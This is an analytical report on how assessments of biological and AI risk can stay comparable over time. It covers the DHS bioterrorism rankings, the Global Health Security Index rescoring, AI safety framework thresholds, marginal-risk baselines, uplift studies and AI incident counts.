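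Most of the experts behind the probabilities in DHS's 2006 assessment came from Battelle, and DHS planned to draw on a much wider group afterwards. *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how other departments became more involved. In 2006 DHS waited until it had a draft before asking the health department to comment. It later set up working groups in which experts from several agencies regularly examined the results, and another group for intelligence specialists. The 2006 ranking covered only immediate deaths, but DHS promised to count illnesses and indirect economic damage in later rounds.

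These were sensible improvements, but new experts and new consequences can move an agent up or down the ranking. GAO found that DHS had no written procedures for developing the assessments and relied on personal relationships between officials. A later team would therefore have had trouble repeating the 2006 method.

DHS also made comparison harder by reporting each agent's share of the total risk but not the total. A change that affected all 28 agents equally therefore wouldn't have shown up. The committee told DHS to report the risk itself, because that is what risk managers need.

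Outsiders can't compare the rounds because DHS classified them. Officials with access could compare the rankings, with some caution about the change of experts, but they couldn't use the 2006 shares to judge whether bioterrorism as a whole had become more dangerous. DHS would have had to keep the total and run the 2006 inputs through each new version of the model to make that comparison possible.

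A ranking is enough for some decisions. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reports that DHS used the biological assessments to check that BioWatch, its detection programme, could generally detect the most dangerous agents. But only two of 12 emergency response plans drew directly on DHS's risk assessments, and officials responsible for two others said they hadn't known the assessments existed. By then DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments of biological, chemical and other weapons.

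### Strategies that list tasks

Governments and commissions also publish repeated strategies and reports on biodefense, but these mostly track what governments should do. The White House's National Biodefense Strategies of 2018 and 2022 both have five goals, which cover understanding the risks, prevention, preparation, response and recovery. The 2022 strategy added some measurable targets, such as developing a vaccine within 100 days. After the next major outbreak, anyone can check whether the government met that target. Neither strategy gives a probability of attack that a later edition could update.

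The Defense Department's 2023 Biodefense Posture Review covers threats in more detail, including those from particular states, but describes them in words. The 2015 and 2024 blueprints from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former US officials, are mainly lists of recommendations. Comparing them shows which tasks the commission still considers unfinished, but gives little evidence of whether the danger has grown, since the commission can repeat a recommendation simply because nobody acted on it.

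The White House published the 2022 biodefense strategy in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A numerical estimate of the biological threat in that document would have been a useful baseline for measuring the effect of AI.

### Rescoring the Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index is a better example of a consistent series, although it measures preparedness rather than threat. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security launched it in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

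Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) describes a major revision prompted by the pandemic. The number of questions rose from 140 to 171, with new ones on topics such as contact tracing and misinformation. Some yes-or-no questions gained a middle score for countries whose plans covered only one disease. The 2019 edition weighted its six categories by expert opinion, but the 2021 edition weighted them equally.

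To keep the series comparable, the researchers rescored the 2019 edition with the new questions and weights. According to GHS Index staff, the rescoring used only information that was public by 2019. *Changes in indicator framework of the Global Health Security Index* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two editions. Its published averages appear below with the US scores from two GHS Index country profiles, *United States* and *United States of America* (2021).

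| Score out of 100 | 2019, as first published | 2019, rescored | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 195 countries | 40.2 | 38.8 | 38.9 |
| United States, overall | 83.5 | about 76.3 | 75.9 |
| United States, detection and reporting | 98.2 | 75.3 | 80.1 |
| United States, rapid response | 79.7 | 72.8 | 65.7 |

Rescoring reversed two of these trends. Without it, the world average would have appeared to fall by 1.3 points, but on the consistent series it rose by 0.1, which Li and colleagues found was not statistically significant. The US score for detection and reporting would have appeared to fall by 18 points, when it had improved by almost five.

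Most of the revision to the overall US score came from new questions, new scoring rules and changes within the categories, which together lowered it by almost seven points. The new category weights lowered it by less than half a point, since counting the six original category scores equally would have given the United States about 83.1 in 2019.

Even in a consistent series, a steady average can hide large changes. Li and colleagues report that the average score for trade and travel restrictions fell by 58.3 points, presumably because many governments closed their borders during the pandemic. This score is one of seven indicators in one of six equally weighted categories, so the drop lowered the world's overall average by about 1.4 points. Without the drop, that average would have risen by about 1.5 points instead of 0.1.

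The project rescored earlier years again in July 2026, for an edition covering 54 African countries. The average on the rescored series was 31.0 in 2019, 32.4 in 2021 and 41.5 in 2026, according to GHS Index's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026). The new edition has 190 questions. Researchers answered the new questions for earlier years, in most cases using only sources that existed at the time, according to GHS Index's *Methodology*. They also rescaled the scores against the African countries alone, so these figures are not on the same scale as the worldwide ones.

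Twelve requests for changes to questions came too late for the full procedure. For four of those questions, the researchers assumed that any country without a capacity in 2026 had also lacked it in 2019 and 2021. But countries can lose capacities, and the same edition found that fewer countries still had their pandemic-era guidelines on measures other than medicines and vaccines. If a country had lost a capacity covered by the four questions, its earlier scores would be too low and its progress would be overstated. Because this affects only four of 190 questions, it probably accounts for little of the nine-point rise since 2021.

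More generally, the researchers accept only public evidence, partly to encourage governments to publish more, so a country's score can rise merely because it has put an existing plan online. The index is therefore most reliable for capacities that governments must make public anyway, such as laws, and less reliable for sensitive matters such as laboratory security.

### What preparedness scores missed

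The United States had the highest score on the 2019 GHS Index. By the time the 2021 edition appeared, it had recorded close to 800,000 COVID-19 deaths, the most of any country, according to Devex's *World ‘dangerously unprepared’ for future pandemics, 2021 GHS Index finds*, which also reported doubts about such assessments. This is an awkward result for an index of pandemic preparedness, but total deaths are a crude test because they depend on population, and a single country can't show whether high scores generally went with better outcomes.

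GHS Index staff defended the index by saying that the United States had more capacities than any other country but also the lowest possible score for public confidence in government. Economist Impact describes the index as a measure of existing capacities and not a prediction, since political decisions and chance also affect what happens. That distinction is reasonable, but it limits how much a government can infer about its safety from an improved score.

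The pandemic led the researchers to conclude that health systems and the wider risk environment, which includes political stability and trust, had mattered more than the 2019 weights implied. The rescored 2019 figures therefore contain some hindsight. They are the right ones for measuring change between 2019 and 2021, but anyone testing whether the index anticipated the pandemic needs the original scores. That test would be impossible if the publisher replaced the original scores with the new ones.

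### A measure of AI's part in biological risk

Reviewers can examine many of the AI tools that a terrorist might use, which makes this part of the biological threat easier to observe than a terrorist's choice of weapon. In 2025 the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index of AI-enabled biological tools, which are specialised models that scientists use for tasks such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus will mutate.

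*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how researchers defined eight categories of tool, searched for examples and found 1,131. They selected 57 of the most advanced, studied how each might be misused, and combined their judgements into a composite score. The score depended mainly on which of the tool's capabilities could help someone do harm, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

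RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 AI biological tools "red", the highest level of concern, and 15 "amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools were open source.

The procedure is repeatable, but the red share, about 23%, would make a poor yearly indicator. The 57 tools are a selection of the most advanced ones, so their scores don't show how common dangerous tools are among all 1,131. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a new edition could consist largely of different tools. If the red share then rose to 35%, readers wouldn't know whether the field had become more dangerous or the researchers had chosen different tools. A composite score also mixes what a tool can do with how easily people can get it, so a reader following AI capabilities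 would need to see its parts separately.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the tools it assessed, so outsiders can't settle such questions by rating the same tools again. Security is a good reason to withhold a list of the most dangerous tools, but the researchers could still rate the original 57 again in private and publish how many had changed level.

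RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it will update continuously instead of publishing in editions. The Observatory will eventually use automated web searches to find new tools and a language model to help sort them before experts review the results. Governments should get warnings sooner, but a better search will also find more tools, so the count of dangerous ones could rise even in a year when developers released fewer of them. To distinguish better searching from new releases, RAND could record when each tool was released as well as when the search found it.

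A red rating also doesn't account for whether anyone intends to misuse the tool, or whether they could carry out the laboratory work that follows. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI can help assess the ability to do this work, but intent is still as hard to observe as it was for DHS in 2006.

*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a simpler kind of publication, reports what had changed since the previous edition came out in March. It is the spring 2026 edition of a series for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Teran found "steady, incremental progress" in AI-enabled biological tools and judged that the more consequential changes had been in policy, including a bipartisan US bill to require screening of DNA orders. This is more direct than the Annual Threat Assessment's passages on AI, where readers have to find the changes for themselves. But if the next edition also reports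 steady progress, readers won't be able to tell whether the pace was the same.

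## Risk compared with what: which baseline should be fixed?

How dangerous an AI model looks depends on what the assessor compares it with. A new chatbot may make some attacks much easier than they would be in a world without chatbots, yet add almost nothing to what people can already do with existing ones. If a yearly assessment switched from the first baseline to the second, the risk would appear to fall sharply even though nothing had become safer.

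Marginal risk is the risk that a new AI model adds to a stated baseline, which is the reference point for the comparison:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk at the baseline

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts marginal risk with absolute risk, the total amount. Marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to estimate their total probability well.

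*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline already includes the most risk-enabling models now available. The paper reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which kind they use. It mainly warns about a shift towards post-AI baselines, because every new model could then look safe while the total risk became unacceptable.

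### How small steps add up

Suppose the risk starts at 100 and a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 25% to the existing risk. Five models come out in turn, and each adds 20% to the risk left by the one before.

| Model | Risk after release | Increase over the previous level | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 144 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 173 | 20% | 73% |
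| 4 | 207 | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 249 | 20% | 149% |

All five models pass, but the total risk is now about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) the original level. If the regulator had kept the original baseline, the second model would have failed.

Writing the limit in absolute terms helps only partly. Koessler and colleagues recommend absolute terms because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. In the table, the third model adds 29 points, so a limit of 25 points would stop it. But five models that added 20 points each would all pass and together double the risk.

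The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that real models add risk at a steady rate. Still, the arithmetic shows why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of exponential growth in risk if developers use existing models as the baseline. The paper is especially critical of developers who would judge each open-weight release against their own previous one.

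### What the companies compare their models with

Some AI companies use both kinds of baseline in the same policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a threshold for AI that could help develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic considers whether a well-funded team could use the model for work that would "otherwise" require one of a few world-leading specialists. A footnote gives an example of what "otherwise" means: a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known kinds of these weapons has no dated baseline.

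In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry depends on how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the reference point is what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. The cybersecurity threshold mentions only "existing bottlenecks", which will change as attackers get better tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI still applied it in September, when *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

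OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework has three tiers for biological and chemical risk, and it keeps the 2021 tools as the baseline for the middle tier. For the lowest tier, it compares the model with public information or search engines but gives no date, so that baseline moves whenever search engines improve.

The table adds four other companies' policies, as Williams and colleagues quoted them in October 2025.

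| Policy | Comparison | Kind of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023, for new chemical and biological weapons | Pre-AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The tools of 2021, for known biological and chemical threats | Pre-AI |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security, when setting security levels | Post-AI |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the harm would happen without "this particular model" | Post-AI in effect |
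| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | Post-AI |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Other public research or existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear |

Google has since replaced the version in the table with version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

Even the two pre-AI baselines differ. OpenAI's is 2021, before ChatGPT, while Anthropic's is the best models of 2023, which include GPT-4. Any help GPT-4 gave would-be attackers therefore counts as added risk for OpenAI but as part of the baseline for Anthropic.

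OpenAI and Anthropic also compare themselves with competitors at a later stage. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Competitors' models can therefore affect how much protection OpenAI requires, although it uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

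This kind of provision is fairly new. Williams and colleagues found none in OpenAI's original 2023 framework and only a narrow one, for an "extreme emergency", in Anthropic's policy from the same year. Google DeepMind added a broad version in February 2025 and removed part of it seven months later. Anyone comparing a company's decisions over several years therefore has to check whether the baseline also changed.

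### A dated baseline can still mean two things

"Compared with 2023" could mean compared with the world as it was in 2023, or with today's world if it still had only the AI of 2023. Suppose the risk of some attack was 100 in 2023. Cheaper laboratory equipment alone would have raised it to 130 by now, but with new AI it is 180. The risk has risen by 80 points since 2023, but AI is responsible for only 50 of them. To track AI's contribution, an assessor needs the figure of 130, which nobody can observe directly.

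Risk modellers try to estimate that missing figure. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)*, they start from the historical frequency of similar events, add case studies and incident reports, and ask experts to review each scenario. They then estimate how the probabilities change when attackers use language models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse (2025)* applies a similar approach to crimes such as ransomware attacks on small businesses. It compares a world without significant AI use to one in which every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully, so the estimated difference could exceed the risk AI adds today.

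Estimating the pre-AI risk will get harder each year. As more criminals use AI, recent incident records will include its effects, and modellers will have to rely on older records that reflect current technology and defences less well. The problem doesn't arise for some risks, such as an AI system escaping human control, because the risk without AI is zero and marginal risk therefore equals absolute risk.

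### When one more model changes little

The best argument for a post-AI baseline is that a company controls only its own model. If anyone can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, withholding the company's model may deprive scientists of a useful tool without stopping any terrorists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly considers company safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

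Other fields also compare new risks with existing ones. In biosecurity, people sometimes argue that one more laboratory working with a virus adds little risk if several already do, though such laboratories are under strict oversight. A European transport principle forbids new systems to be more dangerous than existing ones, which is stricter than allowing a small increase each time.

Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which lowering safeguards to a competitor's level would leave the total risk from misuse unchanged, assuming equally capable models. Attackers must know that the competitor's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For instance, an attacker might stay with a famous chatbot without realising that an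 obscure one has weaker safeguards.

The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm more people if it reaches more users. It is weaker still for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance is almost 2%.

Companies may also find it hard to tell what a competitor's model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't yet determined whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold. It would know even less about a competitor's model and the safeguards around it.

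A post-AI baseline can also leave risk uncounted. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models in the same month. Each assumes that the other will release its model, finds that its own would add almost no risk, and releases it. Together they have added all of the new risk, but neither company's assessment includes it. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway.

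A post-AI baseline is therefore reasonable for a decision about one release, especially when attackers already know about a free equivalent and can easily use it. It is a poor basis for a yearly trend because it includes each new model as soon as that model appears.

### The control group changes too

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. In studies of weapons and cyberattacks, researchers usually compare AI with internet searches. An "internet only" group was a fair stand-in for a world without chatbots in 2023. It is a much less accurate one in 2026, because search engines now include AI-written answers and many participants have learned from chatbots before the study.

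The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one such study, in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) for a virology task. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol of a group that used only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the study gives strong evidence of an effect but only a rough idea of its size. The study measured whether people could write a feasible protocol, and someone who had one could still fail in the laboratory.

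Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the result would imply a success rate of about 54% with AI, with the ends of the interval implying 41% and 66%.

Suppose researchers repeat this invented version of the study in 2026. The AI group again reaches 54%, but the internet group rises to 40% because its search engine now offers AI answers. The odds ratio falls from 4.7 to about 1.8. Twice as many people with an ordinary search engine can now do the task, but a reader who saw only the two ratios might conclude that AI had become less dangerous.

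Drift can also exaggerate uplift. Practised users may get more out of an unchanged model, which would raise the AI group's score. The control group may also score lower than the novices of 2023 did if its members normally work with AI and have to work without it.

Researchers can limit these effects by listing exactly which tools each group may use and recording how much experience participants have with AI. They could also use three groups:

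- one with saved web pages and a search tool without AI
- one with today's ordinary internet, including free AI tools
- one with the new model

Comparing the new model with today's internet gives a post-AI result. Comparing it with the saved web pages gives only an approximate pre-AI result, because participants have already learned things from chatbots. At a minimum, researchers should publish every group's success rate as well as the ratio, so that readers can see which group's rate changed.

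### Who counts as human level?

A human baseline is the score or working time of people on the same tasks given to the AI. Many claims about dangerous capabilities, such as the claim that a model outperforms expert biologists, depend on one. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these baselines need to be more rigorous and transparent, and provide a reporting checklist. Common faults include small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

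AISI's biology and chemistry tests show how much a comparison between AI and human experts depends on which experts are chosen. Each test has more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts with PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, AI models went from about 40% below the expert score in 2022 to about 60% above it in 2025, or from roughly 23% of the marks to 61%. If AISI had recruited stronger biologists who scored 50%, the same models would have finished only about 22% ahead and would have overtaken the experts later.

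The trend would still have been upward with different experts, because AISI compares every year's models with the same expert score. The choice of experts changes the size of the models' lead and the date they overtake the experts, but not the models' own scores. Publishing those scores beside the human comparison lets readers check this.

The number of people tested also matters. If individual experts' scores typically vary by 15 points around their average, the average of ten experts has a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with about 3 points for a hundred experts. A model that beats the average of ten experts by 5 points may therefore not be better than experts in general.

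Human baselines also go out of date. Biologists tested in 2024 without AI tools may no longer represent how biologists work. But if assessors test a new group with AI tools, the human score will probably rise and the models' lead will shrink, even if the models are just as good as before. Keeping the old score is better for tracking a trend, but to decide whether AI can now replace a professional, assessors need a new score from people using their normal tools, which they should label as a separate baseline. The same choice affects the Stanford AI Index when it scales results to human performance, and METR when it measures tasks by how long they take people.

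Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a broader reference group, the population of the whole world. They define the difficulty of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has difficulty 2. A model's level would then have a meaning that doesn't depend on a particular test or group of experts.

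No one has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues therefore take results from school tests, reasoning tests and other public sources, describe the test-takers to a language model, and have it estimate how everyone else would have done. To check the method, they had language models predict the results of all participants from those of one subgroup, such as younger people.

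This worked well on a set of reasoning questions called ICAR, where the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 when the researchers used the subgroup's results unchanged. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for schoolchildren, the error was 12 to 16 points. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the actual results, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results. The language models thus seem to have made the ordering of questions worse on the test with the greatest differences between countries, which is a bad sign for a method intended to cover the whole world.

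The scale isn't yet uniform either. Going up one level in the amount of material to process makes success about 32 times rarer, but going up one level in knowledge makes it only about five times rarer. One-level gains therefore aren't comparable across abilities, although Romero and colleagues' calibration is meant to correct for this.

For a yearly assessment, the main advantage is that assessors could place new tests on the scale without recruiting new people each time. They would have to fix the reference year and the language model that makes the estimates, since changing either could shift the scale. Much of the underlying school data dates from 2003 to 2011, so it is out of date but still useful as a human baseline from before chatbots.

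### Matching the baseline to the question

| Question | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| How much has AI raised this risk overall? | Pre-AI, with a fixed date and list of tools |
| What would releasing this model change? | Post-AI, with the available models named |
| What have new models added since the last edition? | The models and safeguards listed in that edition |
| Can AI do what professionals now do? | A new human baseline, with their usual tools |

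A long series should keep the pre-AI baseline fixed, because "the best models available" refers to different models in every edition. In principle, readers could calculate the total increase from a complete set of yearly increases, but small errors would accumulate. If each of the five 20% increases in the earlier example could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, the final risk could be from 2.0 to 3.1 times the starting risk.

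Reporting both comparisons usually takes little extra work. Most of the work is testing the new model, and assessors can compare the result with both a stored pre-AI figure and a current competitor. Uplift studies are the main exception because a third group requires more participants, but researchers could include that group every few years instead of every time.

Anthropic has already adopted part of this approach. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess both overall and marginal risk. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If its decision to proceed depends heavily on that comparison, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

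## How can definitions, risk thresholds and incident counts be kept consistent?

A company can keep the same baseline for years and still change what it counts as dangerous. AI developers set risk thresholds, the capability levels that call for stronger safeguards, in safety frameworks that they revise often. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. By contrast, ISO, the international standards body, reviews its standards every five years, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025).

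AI incident counts have a similar weakness. They depend on what the people counting accept as an incident and on whether anyone reports it to them.

### Three companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for AI that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Usually a lower level covers help for people with little training, and a higher one covers help with new kinds of weapon. The table traces the lower level. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

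| Framework | What puts a model at the lower level | Would a model at this level in the previous version still be there? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" | First version |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" make CBRN weapons | Only if the misuse involved such weapons and such people |
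| Anthropic, July 2026 | It helps the same people make chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Yes, unless it helped only with nuclear, radiological or smaller weapons |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | People with "basic training" could use it to make a CBRN threat, or experts to develop a new one | First version |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical threats | Only if it helped novices, and with these threats |
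| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | It significantly helps "a non-expert" develop known biological threats | First version |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It helps a "low-resourced actor" become much more able to cause mass casualties | Unclear, because resources have replaced expertise |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It gives "low to medium resourced actors" help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Probably, but someone has to estimate the expected harm |

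The last change is larger than it looks, because it moved Google DeepMind from a capability threshold towards a risk threshold. Expected harm depends on both what an attacker can do and how likely an attack is. Google DeepMind (2025) said the revision "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the most critical threats.

OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", changed even more. In 2023 a model could reach it by enabling anyone, without further training, to make a known CBRN threat. OpenAI removed that criterion in 2025, so a model must now either enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. A model that untrained people could use to make a known biological weapon would therefore have been Critical in 2023 but only High in 2025. OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop developing a Critical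 model until it has specified adequate safeguards, while a High model mainly needs safeguards before release.

Anthropic has revised its higher level twice since introducing it in March 2025. The original threshold was a substantial boost to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In February 2026 it became significant help for groups such as expert-backed teams, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In May Anthropic lowered the required potential harm to "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19, but the model must now stand in for scarce specialists throughout the process rather than just help significantly.

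One of these changes makes the definition stricter and the other makes it looser. A model that gave a team useful but partial help with an extremely destructive weapon could have met the February definition but not the May one. A model that fully replaced the specialists, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would meet the May definition but not the February one. Nobody can therefore convert a February rating into a May one without looking at the test results again.

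### Adding and removing levels

OpenAI had four risk levels in 2023, from Low to Critical, but removed Low and Medium in 2025 because they had played no practical part in its decisions. A commentary on LessWrong, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the lower levels were useful for comparing models on one scale. This is a fair complaint for anyone tracking change. OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for CBRN in 2024, but an equally capable model would get no rating under the new version. Readers would therefore see no progress until a model reached High, although most early progress happens below that level.

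OpenAI brought back a lower level in May 2026, in the separate Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical threats repeat the wording of High and Critical. But Tier 1 covers both models that are barely more useful than a search engine and models that give experts minor help, which the 2023 framework rated separately as Low and Medium.

The two OpenAI documents also define serious harm differently. In the company's own framework, severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the document for regulators, the risks include single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A term such as "meaningful" assistance could therefore apply to much smaller attacks in the document for regulators.

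Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026. These trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it reaches the main threshold, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. They are a sensible early warning, but a count of Google models that had reached "a danger level" would jump in 2026 even if the models had stayed the same.

### Ratings that rest on different evidence

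Two models can receive the same rating under the same definition even when the company has different evidence about them. In 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice, according to the company's *ChatGPT agent*. Another model might be rated High because tests showed that it could. A chart of ratings would not show this difference.

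The evidence about a model can change quickly while the definition of a threshold stays the same, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, it said it now believed Astra met the threshold. A yearly assessment should record the August announcement as a precaution and the September one as a finding, rather than as two steps in the model's development.

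Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because it thinks the old version no longer fits the systems it is building. The rewrite may change that definition. If it does, Astra's rating will be hard to compare with later ones unless OpenAI also rates Astra under the new version.

### Have the companies weakened their commitments?

Companies can change a definition to correct it or to avoid an inconvenient promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some commitments appeared to have become weaker or less specific over time "without clear justification". It adds that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening when companies don't publish logs explaining their changes.

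Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully the framework covers it. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". The criteria have different weights and fall into four groups, which count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. For example, Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups, which average to its overall score of 34%.

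That was the highest score, ahead of OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20% and the median company at 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. The standard was deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young field may naturally fall short of it.

A clear example of a weakened threshold is xAI's framework. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then, xAI's Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. This doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but changes like this most need an explanation.

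The scores are a poor measure of whether thresholds have drifted. A framework earns credit for defining its threshold clearly, wherever the company sets it, so a company could double the risk it accepts and keep its score. The scoring also involves judgement, although at least two other researchers reviewed every score and the team published its reasons for all 780. SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

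Even this project has a break in its series, because SaferAI's first round in 2024 covered everything the companies had published, including research papers, while the new one covers only the frameworks. The choice of documents affects the results a good deal. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20% here, but AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looks at more kinds of evidence, gave them 5% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues plan to keep their method fixed, which should make later rounds easier to compare. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so the complete rewrite of February 2026 will be an early test of the fixed method.

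### What counts as an AI incident

Incident databases should reflect actual harm more directly than capability thresholds do, because they record events that have happened. The three best-known databases collect these events in different ways.

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, covers alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a news article, and editors decide whether to accept it. They group articles about the same event under one incident. The editors don't have to establish that the AI system caused the alleged harm.

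The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software searches the world's news for articles about AI, groups those about the same event, and classifies them. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The monitor finds hundreds of events a month, far more than the human editors of the AI Incident Database accept.

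The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify cases from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. Because the tracker doesn't collect its own cases, a rise in its counts doesn't confirm a rise in the database. One of MIT's dashboards shows each risk type's share of the year's incidents, and MIT suggests asking which shares are growing. Readers also need the totals, as they do with the DHS rankings of biological agents. For example, fraud could grow from 40% of 100 incidents to 60% of 60, even though the number of fraud cases fell from 40 to 36.

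### Why a count can rise

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, which reports its totals each year. That is a rise of 55%, but the number of recorded incidents depends on more than how dangerous AI is:

recorded incidents = use × harmful events per use × share reported × share accepted

Suppose AI use triples in a year while harmful events per use fall by a third. The number of harmful events then doubles (3 × ⅔), say from 1,000 to 2,000. If journalists also become more interested in AI and report 15% of these events instead of 10%, the database grows from 100 incidents to 300. A reader who saw only that the count had tripled couldn't tell that harmful events had doubled or that AI had become safer per use.

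Dividing incident counts by use accounts for growth in use. If recorded incidents double while use triples, incidents per use fall by a third, provided reporting and acceptance stay the same. That rate matters to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but a hospital treating the victims cares about the total, which has doubled.

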